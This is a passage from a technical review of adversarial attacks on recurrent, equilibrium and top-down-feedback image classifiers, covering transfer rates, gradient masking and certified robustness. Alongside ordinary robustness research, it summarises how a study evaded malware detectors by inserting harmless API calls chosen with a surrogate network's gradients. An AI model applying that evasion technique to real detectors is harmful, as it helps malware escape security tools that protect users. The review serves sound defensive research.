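No permitted change could raise it by more than ε · Σ|g_i|. If the signs of s and g agree on a share p of that total, the transferred example achieves 2p − 1 of the maximum, so 55% agreement gives a tenth of the full effect. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If all the g_i are equally large, a random change of the same size to such a photograph typically achieves about 0.26% of the maximum, so 55% agreement has nearly 40 times the effect of noise.

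Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) write in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that the decision boundaries of different networks partly coincide near natural images and diverge farther from them. A long iterative attack can therefore exploit quirks of the source network that other networks may not share. Their method steers attacks back towards natural images. It improved transfer for ten existing attacks, though only between convolutional networks and transformers.

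### What loops and memory should change

Shared features would also produce aligned gradients, so both accounts may be right. But they lead to different expectations for a recurrent target network.

If transfer depends on the features networks learn, recurrence should make little difference as long as single frames contain enough information to solve the task. Attacks that change how a frame looks should then transfer in both directions between feed-forward and recurrent networks. However, a video that fools a recurrent network only because its frames were reordered can't fool a network that averages its scores over frames, because reordering doesn't change the average.

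The gradient account gives less reason to expect transfer. The gradient of an unrolled network is a sum over time steps, and every term except the last contains a product of state Jacobians. If the loop's state decays quickly, the last few terms dominate, and the gradient is that of a short feed-forward network. If the loop is strong, the products favour the directions it amplifies most, and there is no particular reason to expect a feed-forward source network to share those directions. Transfer should then weaken as the loop gets stronger, even between networks with the same features. Testing this would require networks that differ only in loop strength, which none of the studies below used.

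Transfer also depends on timing. In the one-number network from the previous section, the best example for a = 0.5 is also the best for a = 0.9, because both need an error that keeps its sign. At a = −0.9, where the sign has to alternate, that example achieves only about 5% of the possible effect over 50 steps. If an example made for a = −0.9 arrives one step late, every sign is wrong, and it pushes the state almost as far in the opposite direction.

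The attacker may also not know the target's state when the altered input arrives. In a contracting network, this soon stops mattering. It matters more for the two-state latch, because three steps at 0.6 switch it from 0 to 1 but have no effect if it is already at 1.

Some video classifiers average their scores over frames, which weakens an attack on only a few of them. If the attacker alters 7 frames out of 40, the scores for each altered frame have to shift by 5.7 times the correct class's overall lead to cancel it. An attacker who uses a recurrent network to choose the frames can also choose the wrong ones. With a = 0.5, the last frame of a long clip contributes half of the recurrent network's final state, but only a fortieth of a 40-frame average.

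### Malware classifiers

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, used a recurrent surrogate, a GRU with 64 units, to attack many kinds of malware detector. The detectors examined a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system, in windows of 140 calls. Removing calls could break the malware, so the attack only inserted harmless ones, such as reading zero bytes from a file, and used the surrogate's gradients to choose them. The attack had no fixed limit on insertions, but successful attacks lengthened the sequences by less than 0.005% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues tested it on 18,000 malicious samples.

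| Target | Type | Malware that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | recurrent | 100% |
| LSTM | recurrent | 99.99% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | recurrent | 93.48% |
| 1D convolutional network | feed-forward, ReLU | 100% |
| Fully connected network | feed-forward, ReLU | 95.66% |
| Random forest | vote among decision trees | 99.44% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | linear boundary | 70.90% |

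These rates overstate how often adversarial examples transfer without access to the target. The surrogate learned from the target's outputs on 2,240 mostly synthetic sequences generated from 70 real ones, so it was closer to a copy of each target than to an independent network. The attack also checked each altered window against the target and kept inserting calls until the target classified it as benign. This repeated insertion accounts for much of the success, since random changes fooled the fully connected network in 50.29% of cases. The GRU's gradients added the remaining 45 percentage points, which is still substantial evidence that a recurrent network's gradients can guide an attack on a feed-forward ReLU network.

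Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the weaker results on traditional methods such as the SVM to decision boundaries that differ more from the GRU's. This doesn't explain why the attack fooled the random forest, whose boundaries are made of steps, almost every time. Mismatched window sizes made almost no difference, as the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time when the attacker used 100 calls per window and the LSTM used 140. However, an attack that can keep trying has many chances to overcome such a mismatch.

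### Video classifiers

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, ran a cleaner test, because they finished the altered videos on one network before trying them on the others. The task was to recognise human actions in 40-frame clips. The attack altered seven frames, adding noise and slightly displacing pixels, and used a measure of visual similarity to keep the changes small. Mu and colleagues describe the rows of their results table as sources, but their conclusions make sense only if the rows are targets. On that second reading, the altered videos fooled the targets at these rates:

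| Source | LSTM | GRU | Plain RNN | Inception-v3 | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 85% | 100% | 24% | 10% |
| GRU | 85% | 100% | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Plain RNN | 41% | 56% | 100% | 27% | 9% |
| Inception-v3 | 52% | 51% | 82% | 100% | 14% |
| I3D | 55% | 50% | 64% | 38% | 100% |

Inception-v3 is a convolutional network for single images, and I3D applies convolutions across space and time together. The figure between GRU and LSTM is about 85% whichever way the table is read.

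It is hard to know how much of that 85% has to do with recurrence. All three recurrent models received their input from an Inception-v3 front end, so an example that corrupts the front end's output can affect them all. Examples made on Inception-v3 can affect them in the same way. Adversarial videos made on I3D are a better test of whether examples transfer from feed-forward to recurrent networks, and they fooled the LSTM 55% of the time. Some of those errors may be unrelated to the attack, as the LSTM model's accuracy was only 74% before it.

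Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Differences in how the networks use frame order can't fully explain this, because I3D also processes frames in sequence and was the hardest target. The networks also differed in how much a single frame counts. With full access to the network, an attack that altered one well-chosen frame fooled I3D on 99.9% of clips but the LSTM model on only 57%. The most influential frames for the LSTM tended to come early in the clip, while their position varied for the convolutional networks.

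### State-space vision models

More recent tests use vision models based on Mamba. These models cut an image into patches and process them in sequence, carrying a state from one patch to the next. The state resets for each image, so the computation is recurrent but the output depends only on the current image.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, made FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255 and tested them in both directions. For the smallest version of each model, these are the percentages of images that the target still classified correctly:

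| Source | VMamba | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba (state-space) | 42.9 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 69.0 | 36.4 | 67.1 | 76.9 |
| Swin (transformer) | 72.4 | 71.5 | 28.9 | 76.5 |
| ViT (transformer) | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 2.3 |

ViT's examples did about as little damage to ConvNeXt, which is feed-forward, as to VMamba, so the recurrent scan doesn't seem to be a particular barrier to transfer. Sharing state-space layers with the target didn't help the attacker either. Examples from MambaVision, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers, left VMamba with 77.7% accuracy and did less damage to it than ConvNeXt's examples.

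Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, used PGD with a much smaller limit of 1/255. Examples from the small Swin reduced the small VMamba's accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, and examples from VMamba reduced Swin's from 81.2% to 68.4%. They suggest that the two models extract features in similar ways because both process images at several scales. But in larger models, transfer depended heavily on the individual network. Examples from one version of the base-sized VMamba lowered the large Swin's accuracy by 3.5 points, while examples from another version lowered it by 14.7.

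Attacks can transfer much more often when the attacker may edit the image more freely. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, compared attacks that are not limited to small pixel changes, using another state-space model, Vision Mamba. The strongest attack from ConvNeXt to Vision Mamba was DiffAttack, which uses an image generator. Of its examples made on ConvNeXt, 73.1% fooled Vision Mamba, while 49.7% of those made on Vision Mamba fooled ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt examples fooled a ViT at a similar rate, 72.5%, so again the state-space model was not unusual.

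None of these experiments used a vision network with feedback connections, or one that keeps its state from one image to the next. So they can't show how well examples made on a feed-forward network fool a target whose answer depends on earlier images.

### Why a low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness

At the same limit of 8/255, PGD with each model's own gradients reduced the accuracy of all of Malik and colleagues' models almost to zero, including the small VMamba, which had kept 85.9% against ViT's examples. Its earlier resistance shows only that ViT's gradients were poorly suited to finding its weaknesses. Du and colleagues' small VMamba likewise kept 73.9% accuracy against Swin's examples but only 28.3% against an attack using its own gradients.

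A low transfer rate can also be due to the attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that examples from convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still reports far weaker transfer from the convolutional Inception-v3 to a ViT than the other way round. Yet *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reached an average success rate of 86.5% on four transformer-based targets with a ResNet-50 as the source, 13.7 points more than earlier attacks. Its method changes the compressed representation of an image generator, which tends to produce smooth patterns rather than fine pixel noise. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the success rate from ConvNeXt to Vision Mamba ranged from 2.4% to 73.1% depending on the attack, partly because some attacks alter the image more than others.

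High transfer is more informative, because every example that works is proof of a weakness.

### Feedback that exists only during training

Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the input forwards. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would keep separate forward and backward synapses matched in this way. Feedback alignment, a more brain-like training method, instead sends errors back through fixed random weights. The trained network doesn't use these feedback weights to classify inputs, so it is an ordinary feed-forward classifier, without loops or memory.

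Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, trained one small convolutional network with backpropagation and another with feedback alignment, then attacked both with FGSM and two iterative attacks. For the feedback-alignment network, the attacks computed their gradients through the random feedback weights. On handwritten digits, that network's accuracy stayed at about 97% under attack, while the backpropagation network's fell to almost zero. Akrout describes this as "actual robustness".

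The transfer results suggest that the feedback-alignment network's apparent robustness may be due to gradient masking. Examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network on both digits and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Examples made on the feedback-alignment network failed against the backpropagation network on digits, but worked on CIFAR-10 as the permitted change grew. One warning sign of gradient masking is that transferred examples succeed where a white-box attack fails. Another appeared in the digit results, where accuracy hardly fell even at ε = 1, which allows an attacker to replace the whole image on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1.

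The attacks on the feedback-alignment network in Akrout's experiment failed because they followed the wrong gradient, computed through the network's random feedback weights. An attacker who has the network's weights can backpropagate through the forward weights as usual. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about feedback connections that remain active while a network classifies an image.

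## Networks that settle to an equilibrium

Unrolling needs a known number of steps, but some recurrent networks hold the input fixed and update their state until it stops changing, then read the answer from that final state. The final state is usually an attractor, so nearby states return to it. Many researchers therefore expected these networks to recover from small adversarial changes in the same way.

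### Solving for the answer

A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, consists mainly of one layer f, and its output comes from a state z* that this layer leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

The simplest way to find z* is to start at zero and apply f repeatedly. If the state settles, the result is the output of an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights. DEQs often use a faster equation solver such as Broyden's method, which uses its earlier steps to estimate where f(z, x) and z will be equal. The solver stops when the two are close enough or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the maximum first, the network's output may come from a state that isn't an equilibrium.

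In an energy-based network, a function E(θ, x, h) assigns a number, called the energy, to every combination of weights θ, input x and state h. The network reaches equilibrium by changing its state to lower the energy until ∂E/∂h = 0, usually at a minimum. Neighbouring layers influence each other in both directions, so feedback is active while the network classifies an image.

Equilibrium propagation trains these networks by letting them settle twice, as *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) explains. In the free phase, the network settles to a state h⁰. In the nudged phase, the trainer adds βC to the energy, where C is the error of the output and β is a small number, and the network settles to a slightly different state h^β. The gradient of the error with respect to the weights is then approximately

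(1/β) · (∂E/∂θ at h^β − ∂E/∂θ at h⁰)

*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes the small displacement between the two states as an encoded error signal. The rule suits analogue hardware because updating each weight requires information only from the units it connects. An attacker can also use the rule, because the input enters E just as the weights do, so replacing ∂E/∂θ with ∂E/∂x gives the gradient for FGSM or PGD.

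### Why an attractor need not absorb an attack

When a small disturbance pushes a network's state away from an attractor, the state returns to it. An adversarial example changes the input instead, and the input stays changed while the network settles. This shifts the attractor itself, so the network settles to a different equilibrium.

Implicit differentiation shows how far that point moves. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to z at the equilibrium, and B the matrix of derivatives with respect to x. If the input changes by a small amount dx, both sides of z* = f(z*, x) must change equally:

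dz* = J · dz* + B · dx

dz* = (I − J)⁻¹ · B · dx

Here I is the identity matrix. When repeated application of f settles, (I − J)⁻¹ equals I + J + J² + …, so this is the unrolled gradient with infinitely many steps. For the one-number network from the section on unrolling, the movement is w · dx/(1 − a), which is 100w · dx at a = 0.99. With many units, the movement can be large if J has an eigenvalue close to 1, which means that the loop returns a disturbance in some direction almost unchanged. The network also settles slowly in that direction.

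A network can settle quickly and still have an equilibrium that moves far when the input changes slightly. For example, two units with the updates z_1 ← k·z_2 and z_2 ← x reach their only equilibrium, (kx, x), in two steps from any starting state. Changing the input by ε moves the equilibrium value of z_1 by kε, and k can be as large as we like. We can write any feed-forward network this way by treating the activities of all its layers as one state. With L layers, it reaches a unique equilibrium in L steps, whatever the starting state. Having an attractor is therefore not enough to make a network robust, because every feed-forward ReLU classifier has one and not all of them are robust.

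An attractor can also disappear. The latch described earlier loses its resting state at 0 once a constant input exceeds 0.5, which can't be predicted from its gradient at zero input. In networks with several attractors, an attack can also change which of two attractors has the lower energy. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) calculates that a change δ in the units' constant inputs shifts the energy difference between attractors σ and σ′ by about −δ · (σ − σ′), so the attacker should change the input most at the units where the two attractors differ.

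Letting the network change its input would remove the constant influence of a fixed input. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024), a network's energy stayed high while it held an adversarial image fixed and fell once it could alter the image. But the paper uses this to clean images before classification, and an ordinary equilibrium classifier keeps its input fixed.

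### A backward path that skips the forward one

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2022) tested general DEQs on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A DEQ with standard training classified 92.5% of clean images correctly, but none after a ten-step PGD attack. Settling to an equilibrium alone provided no measurable protection.

Evaluating DEQs with adversarial training was harder. In the forward direction, the solver moves through intermediate states z_1, z_2 and so on until it stops. The usual exact gradient ignores this path. It starts from the final state and solves a separate equation for a vector δ:

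δ = ∂L/∂z* + δJ

The gradient with respect to the input is then δB. This formula is correct if the final state is an equilibrium. Otherwise, it describes a different network from the one producing the answers.

That happened when Yang and colleagues trained a DEQ using the exact gradient, with 8 solver steps forward and 7 backward. Throughout the forward run, the difference between f(z, x) and z remained more than 75% as large as f(z, x) itself. The test results were:

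| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.2% |
| PGD, exact gradient | 80.0% |
| PGD, gradient from unrolled steps | 37.1% |
| Square, a black-box attack | 5.9% |

PGD with the exact gradient appeared to raise the network's accuracy slightly, while an attack without gradients removed almost all of it, a clear case of gradient masking. Training with 18 forward and 20 backward steps restored the equilibrium, and attacks using either kind of gradient then left accuracy at about 40%.

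The unrolled gradient in the table, which Yang and colleagues call a phantom gradient, starts from the solver's final state. It applies f a few more times, moving only part of the way at each step, and backpropagates through those steps. Training with this gradient keeps the loop closer to a contraction, so 8 forward steps were enough for the network to settle.

A defender could also stop the solver early and classify from an intermediate state such as z_3. In a network trained with 50 steps in each direction, the standard attack left 36.7% accuracy at the final state but 73.9% at the best intermediate state. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier state has gone through fewer distorted updates. But the attack also used a gradient for the final state, so it was not optimized against the intermediate state.

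They estimated gradients for the intermediate states in two ways. One method updates a separate δ alongside every forward step, reusing the solver's estimate of the inverse matrix. The other unrolls a few steps from a chosen intermediate state. An attack can use one of these gradients or the average of them all. The best of these attacks cut the early-stopping network's accuracy to 12.4%, so most of its apparent advantage came from gradient masking.

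The most successful defence averaged the intermediate states before classifying. With averaging, the DEQ trained with unrolled gradients and 8 forward steps kept 47.12% accuracy under the strongest PGD variant, and the DEQ trained with exact gradients and 50 steps in each direction kept 39.18%. The percentages below compare the DEQ trained with unrolled gradients to ordinary networks of similar size. All the networks had adversarial training, and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes Square.

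| Network | Parameters | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| DEQ, final state | 10 million | 78.0 | 42.7 | 37.3 |
| DEQ, averaged states | 10 million | 79.7 | 47.1 | 48.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| DEQ, final state | 48 million | 82.9 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| DEQ, averaged states | 48 million | 81.2 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

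The table supports a more cautious conclusion than Yang and colleagues' claim that DEQs are about as robust as ordinary networks and sometimes slightly more so. Without averaging, the DEQs are clearly less robust. With averaging, AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, does less damage than ten steps of PGD, which suggests that it was poorly adapted to the averaged output. Using the lower result for each network, both averaged DEQs are slightly less robust than the ordinary network of the same size. Even those results are upper limits on robustness, because the attacks used approximate gradients. Since the solver takes only eight forward steps, an attacker could instead differentiate through those steps directly.

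More recent work has not overturned these findings. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still cites Yang and colleagues on how to attack DEQs without misjudging their robustness. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) present a version whose gradients can be calculated exactly. They developed it to make training more stable, but an attacker could use the exact gradients too.

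### Equilibrium propagation under attack

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, reported more encouraging results without adversarial training. Their network had four convolutional layers with feedback between neighbouring layers, followed by a separate readout layer. It settled for up to 250 steps. They compared it with an ordinary CNN of similar structure, a vision transformer and two CNNs with adversarial training. The first column of results is their reported mean over four attacks at several strengths on CIFAR-10. The other two show accuracy at a limit of 8/255:

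| Network | Reported mean | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Equilibrium network | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| CNN, weaker adversarial training | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| CNN, stronger adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The equilibrium network also kept its accuracy of 0.88 on clean images, while the adversarially trained CNNs reached 0.82 and 0.74. But the means understate how far it fell behind them under strong attacks, because they include very small changes and the weaker black-box attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the equilibrium network had less than half the accuracy of the CNN with stronger adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its score of 0.06 was no better than the ordinary CNN's 0.07.

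The reported means are also hard to reconcile with the individual results. For each network, the paper gives 16 accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10. These average 0.26 for the ordinary CNN, 0.49 for the equilibrium network and 0.50 to 0.53 for the adversarially trained networks. The reported means rank the networks in the same order, but they apparently include something else.

The first of Mansingh and colleagues' two arguments against gradient masking is that AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, gave results similar to PGD. However, the CIFAR-10 results for the equilibrium network probably contain an error. Its accuracies under AutoAttack, with limits from 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel, are 0.86, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.15. The same four numbers appear for PGD with a limit on the total Euclidean length of the change. These are different attacks with different budgets, and no other network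 has matching rows, so at least one of the two rows is doubtful. This weakens any argument based on their similarity.

The second check varied how many settling steps PGD used to compute its gradient. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose from 10, and the curves for 60 and 70 steps coincided. We would expect this if the gradient were approaching the implicit one, and it makes it unlikely that the attack failed simply because it unrolled too few steps. But the check can't show that the gradient points in a useful direction, since the latch at zero, for example, has a gradient of zero however many steps the attacker unrolls.

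Other results also count against severe masking. White-box attacks reduced the network's accuracy to between 0.08 and 0.15 at their strongest settings, and Square did less damage than AutoAttack, as expected without severe masking. However, PGD used only 20 steps, and Mansingh and colleagues don't report testing adversarial examples made on other networks or redesigning a white-box attack after the first ones fell short. So the tests rule out the crude masking that Yang and colleagues found, but they could still moderately overestimate robustness.

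It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from feedback, because the two CNNs differed in their training rule as well, and the ordinary one had batch normalisation, which rescales activity after each convolution. Training the same feedback network with backpropagation through time would help to separate these causes. Later work, such as *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025), has extended equilibrium propagation to larger networks, but no one seems to have independently re-tested the robustness result.

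### Guaranteeing an equilibrium by design

A general DEQ may have no equilibrium, or several. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, restrict the weights so that there is always exactly one. Their layer is

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where σ can be the ReLU. The restriction requires that, for some positive number m and every vector v,

v · Wv ≤ (1 − m) · ‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the ordinary length of v. The condition limits how strongly the loop can reinforce its own activity but not how strongly it can oppose it. For example, a single unit may have a self-connection of −5. The equation z = ReLU(−5z + x) then has exactly one solution, which is z = x/6 for positive x. Repeatedly updating z from zero never reaches this solution, because z alternates between x and 0. Moving z only one-sixth of the way towards −5z + x before applying the ReLU reaches it in one step. Winston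 and Kolter use this damped iteration and a faster related method, and both are guaranteed to converge for suitable step sizes.

The same condition limits how far the equilibrium can move. Let Δz be the difference between the equilibria for two inputs that differ by Δx. For a ReLU, the squared change in the output is never larger than the change in the output times the change in the input. Adding this up over all units gives

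‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz · (WΔz + UΔx) ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖² + ‖U‖ · ‖Δz‖ · ‖Δx‖

and therefore

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖ / m

where ‖U‖ is the most by which U can stretch a vector. If the correct class leads by more than this movement could reverse, no attack within the limit can change the answer. The bound has the same form as the one for contracting loops, with m in place of 1 − q, but it also covers loops such as the −5 example, which are not contractions.

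*Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) gives bounds of this kind that avoid the exponential growth with depth seen in comparable bounds for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) builds the limit on sensitivity into the network. Havens, Araujo and colleagues later showed that monotone networks and several other designs with limited sensitivity are special cases of that approach.

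Winston and Kolter report that ordinary training normally pushes W outside the permitted range, so the restriction excludes solutions that training would otherwise find. It also excludes hysteresis, because a network with only one resting state per input can't store a bit in its choice of resting state. The latch, for example, has a self-connection of 2, far above the limit of 1 − m.

The certificates can also be loose. The bound above uses Euclidean length, but attackers usually face a limit per pixel. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, about 55 times the change in any one number. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) obtained tighter bounds and called the earlier bound for per-pixel limits "rather crude". *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium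 Models* (Müller, 2021) described existing methods as either imprecise or severely limited in scale, and proposed a verifier meant to avoid both problems.

In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) certified general DEQs with a method that works for any classifier. They ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of an image and used the most common answer. If the network gives one answer often enough, then with high statistical confidence no change to the image up to a certain Euclidean length can alter the most common answer. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, an answer given 84% of the time is certified against changes up to a length of about 0.5.

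On CIFAR-10, their DEQ was correct and certified up to that length for 45% of images, compared with 41% for a feed-forward ResNet-110. The equilibrium design therefore made little difference to the result, but it slowed certification to 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88 seconds per image from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

To save time, Gao and colleagues started the solver for each noisy copy from the previous copy's final state. This made certification up to seven times faster, but with so few solver steps, the answer for one copy could depend on the copy before it. A solver that took no steps, for example, would repeat the first answer for every copy. To correct for this, they re-ran some of the copies from zero and reduced the certified size to allow for disagreements. Reusing the final state can give a DEQ memory between images, which it doesn't have when it restarts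 from zero.

### Associative memories

The attractor argument is sound when the disturbance affects only the starting state. For example, Hopfield networks, an early model of memory, store patterns as attractors, start from a damaged copy of one and settle to the original. The damaged copy sets only the starting state and doesn't remain as a fixed input, so the network can remove the damage completely.

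Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, calculated how much deliberate damage such a network can repair. Their network learns from M noisy examples of a hidden pattern with N entries, each +1 or −1. The attacker starts from the hidden pattern and replaces a share of its entries with those of one noisy example. If the share is too large, the network settles on that example instead of the hidden pattern. For a network in which units interact in groups of four, at the noise level they simulated, the largest safe share is

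α^(1/3) / (1 + α^(1/3)), where α = 6M/N²

This gives a third of the entries at α = 1/8 and half at α = 1, so more training examples make the network more robust. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula. Random replacements did much less harm than this targeted attack.

The best-known robustness result for associative memories comes from a different test, in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017). The network in that paper classifies handwritten digits using 2,000 learned patterns. It compares the image with each pattern and raises positive match scores to a power n. At n = 2 or 3, it behaves like a ReLU network, and its patterns are features that several digits share. At n = 20 or 30, most patterns are prototypes, which resemble whole digits. The error rate on clean images was between 1.4% and 1.8% for all four values of n.

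For each network, Krotov and Hopfield altered all 10,000 test images until they just crossed its decision boundary. Each network misclassified about 99% of its own altered images, as the method guaranteed. The network with n = 30 still correctly classified 97% of the images altered for the networks with n = 2 and 3. This result measures how well the examples transfer between networks, so it is only weak evidence of robustness.

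The size of the changes needed is more relevant. At n = 2 or 3, the altered images looked like the original with a little noise. At n = 30, they looked like a blend of two digits, so a person might hesitate too. Krotov and Hopfield showed this with sample images but didn't report the sizes of the changes. An attack that searched for the smallest change might find less visible ones.

The experiment also doesn't test attractors, because the class units started in the "off" state and were updated only once, so the network never settled. Krotov and Hopfield describe it as equivalent to a feed-forward network with a strongly nonlinear activation function. They found that using such functions in ordinary networks also helped, but less than their full method.

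Thériault and Tantari attribute the difference between the two regimes to the attractors available to an attacker. With features, an attack can pull the network towards a stored example that is barely related to the correct pattern. With accurate prototypes, every stored example is close to a meaningful pattern, so retrieving one is not an error. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the same explanation, which applies when the examples are clean enough to serve as prototypes. This is easier with centred handwritten digits than with photographs.

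## Vision networks with top-down feedback

In the visual cortex, many connections run from higher areas back to lower ones. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, these connections carry predictions of the lower areas' activity, and the errors in those predictions correct the higher areas. Several groups have built such loops into image classifiers. They reasoned that an adversarial image should match the network's reconstruction of it poorly, and that correcting the mismatch over several passes might undo the attack. Unlike the equilibrium networks above, these classifiers usually stop after a small, fixed number of passes, so an attacker can unroll them into feed-forward networks.

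### One perturbed image through the loop

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, give a version of the update that can be added to existing convolutional networks. Let r_n be the activity of layer n, with r_0 the image itself, and let p_n be the prediction of r_n that layer n + 1 sends down. After one ordinary forward pass, each layer repeatedly updates its activity:

r_n ← β · F(r_{n−1}) + λ · p_n + (1 − β − λ) · r_n − α · ∇E_{n−1}

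The first term is the usual feed-forward signal, the second is the feedback and the third is a memory of the layer's previous activity. In the last term, E_{n−1} is the mean squared difference between the activity of the layer below and layer n's prediction of it. This term uses the gradient of E_{n−1} with respect to r_n to move layer n towards activity that would predict the layer below more accurately. The image stays fixed throughout.

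A network with two pixels and one middle unit r is enough to show what the terms do. The sign of r gives the class. The forward weights are 1 and 4, and the unit's prediction of the image is (r, 0). The clean image (1, 0) gives r = 1 and a perfect reconstruction. An attacker now lowers both pixels by 0.3. The forward signal becomes 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which is the wrong class, while the error gradient is r − 0.7 and pulls r back towards 0.7. With β = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the outcome depends on what the layer above sends down. In the last two rows, λ is 0.3:

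| Feedback from above | First pass | Next three passes | Resting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | −0.5 | −0.02, 0.17, 0.25 | 0.30, correct |
| +1 or −1, following the sign of r | −0.5 | −0.17, −0.14, −0.13 | −0.13, wrong |
| +1, based on other evidence | −0.5 | 0.43, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.53, correct |

In the second row, the attack has already caused an error in the layer above, and feedback from that layer maintains the error. With the same attacked image, this small loop would settle at 0.53 if r started positive, so it has hysteresis.

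A top-down prediction can repair an image if it draws on evidence the attack has not altered, such as other parts of the picture, but it reinforces the error if the attack has changed the higher layer's answer. Random noise often leaves that answer intact, whereas an attacker optimises an adversarial example to change it. Feedback that removes noise may therefore still fail against an attack.

The first row also shows why the choice of comparison matters. Without top-down feedback, the resting state is x_1 + (4/3)x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the pixels. The smallest change to both pixels that flips the class rises from 0.2 to about 0.43, so the network is more robust, but a feed-forward unit with weights 1 and 4/3 would compute the same thing in one pass.

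### What a fair test requires

An attack on such a network should differentiate through every pass, because the last pass produces the output. A gradient taken through only the first pass is the gradient of a different function, as with the −0.5 in the example.

If the network also silences random units while it runs, a single gradient applies to only one random version of it. The attacker then has to average gradients over many versions, a technique called expectation over transformation. The evaluation in *ATAC* (2025), a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, uses this technique to attack the defence's whole pipeline. In a feedback network, each of these gradients has to come from a complete run, because units silenced in one pass affect all later passes.

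Suppose the random part of each gradient entry is typically three times as large as its true value. One sample then gives the correct sign for about 63% of the entries, and the average of 25 samples for about 95%. If the true values are all equally large, FGSM achieves 26% of its full effect with one sample and 90% with 25. A test with one sample per step could therefore make a random network look much more robust than it is. Popovic and colleagues' noisy network, described earlier, lost its apparent advantage in this way.

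Feedback adds parameters and computation, and either could improve accuracy even if the top-down predictions don't help. A fair comparison needs a feed-forward network that matches the feedback network in both, or two feed-forward networks that each match it in one.

### CNN-F

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) introduces CNN-F, a classifier that generates the activity of its lower layers from its current class scores. The feedback reuses the forward weights in reverse. Where the generated activity is negative, the forward pass applies the ReLU to the negated input. On each pass, the forward activity moves a tenth of the way towards the generated activity.

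Without adversarial training, CNN-F was more robust than an ordinary CNN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The more demanding tests combined it with adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, one round of feedback raised the lowest accuracy under any attack from 77.1% to 78.3%, or to 79.6% when the network averaged its class scores over passes. On CIFAR-10, with two rounds and a limit of 8/255, the accuracies were:

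| Attack | CNN | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| PGD through all passes | 42.3 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| SPSA through all passes | 66.6 | 51.5 | 58.8 |

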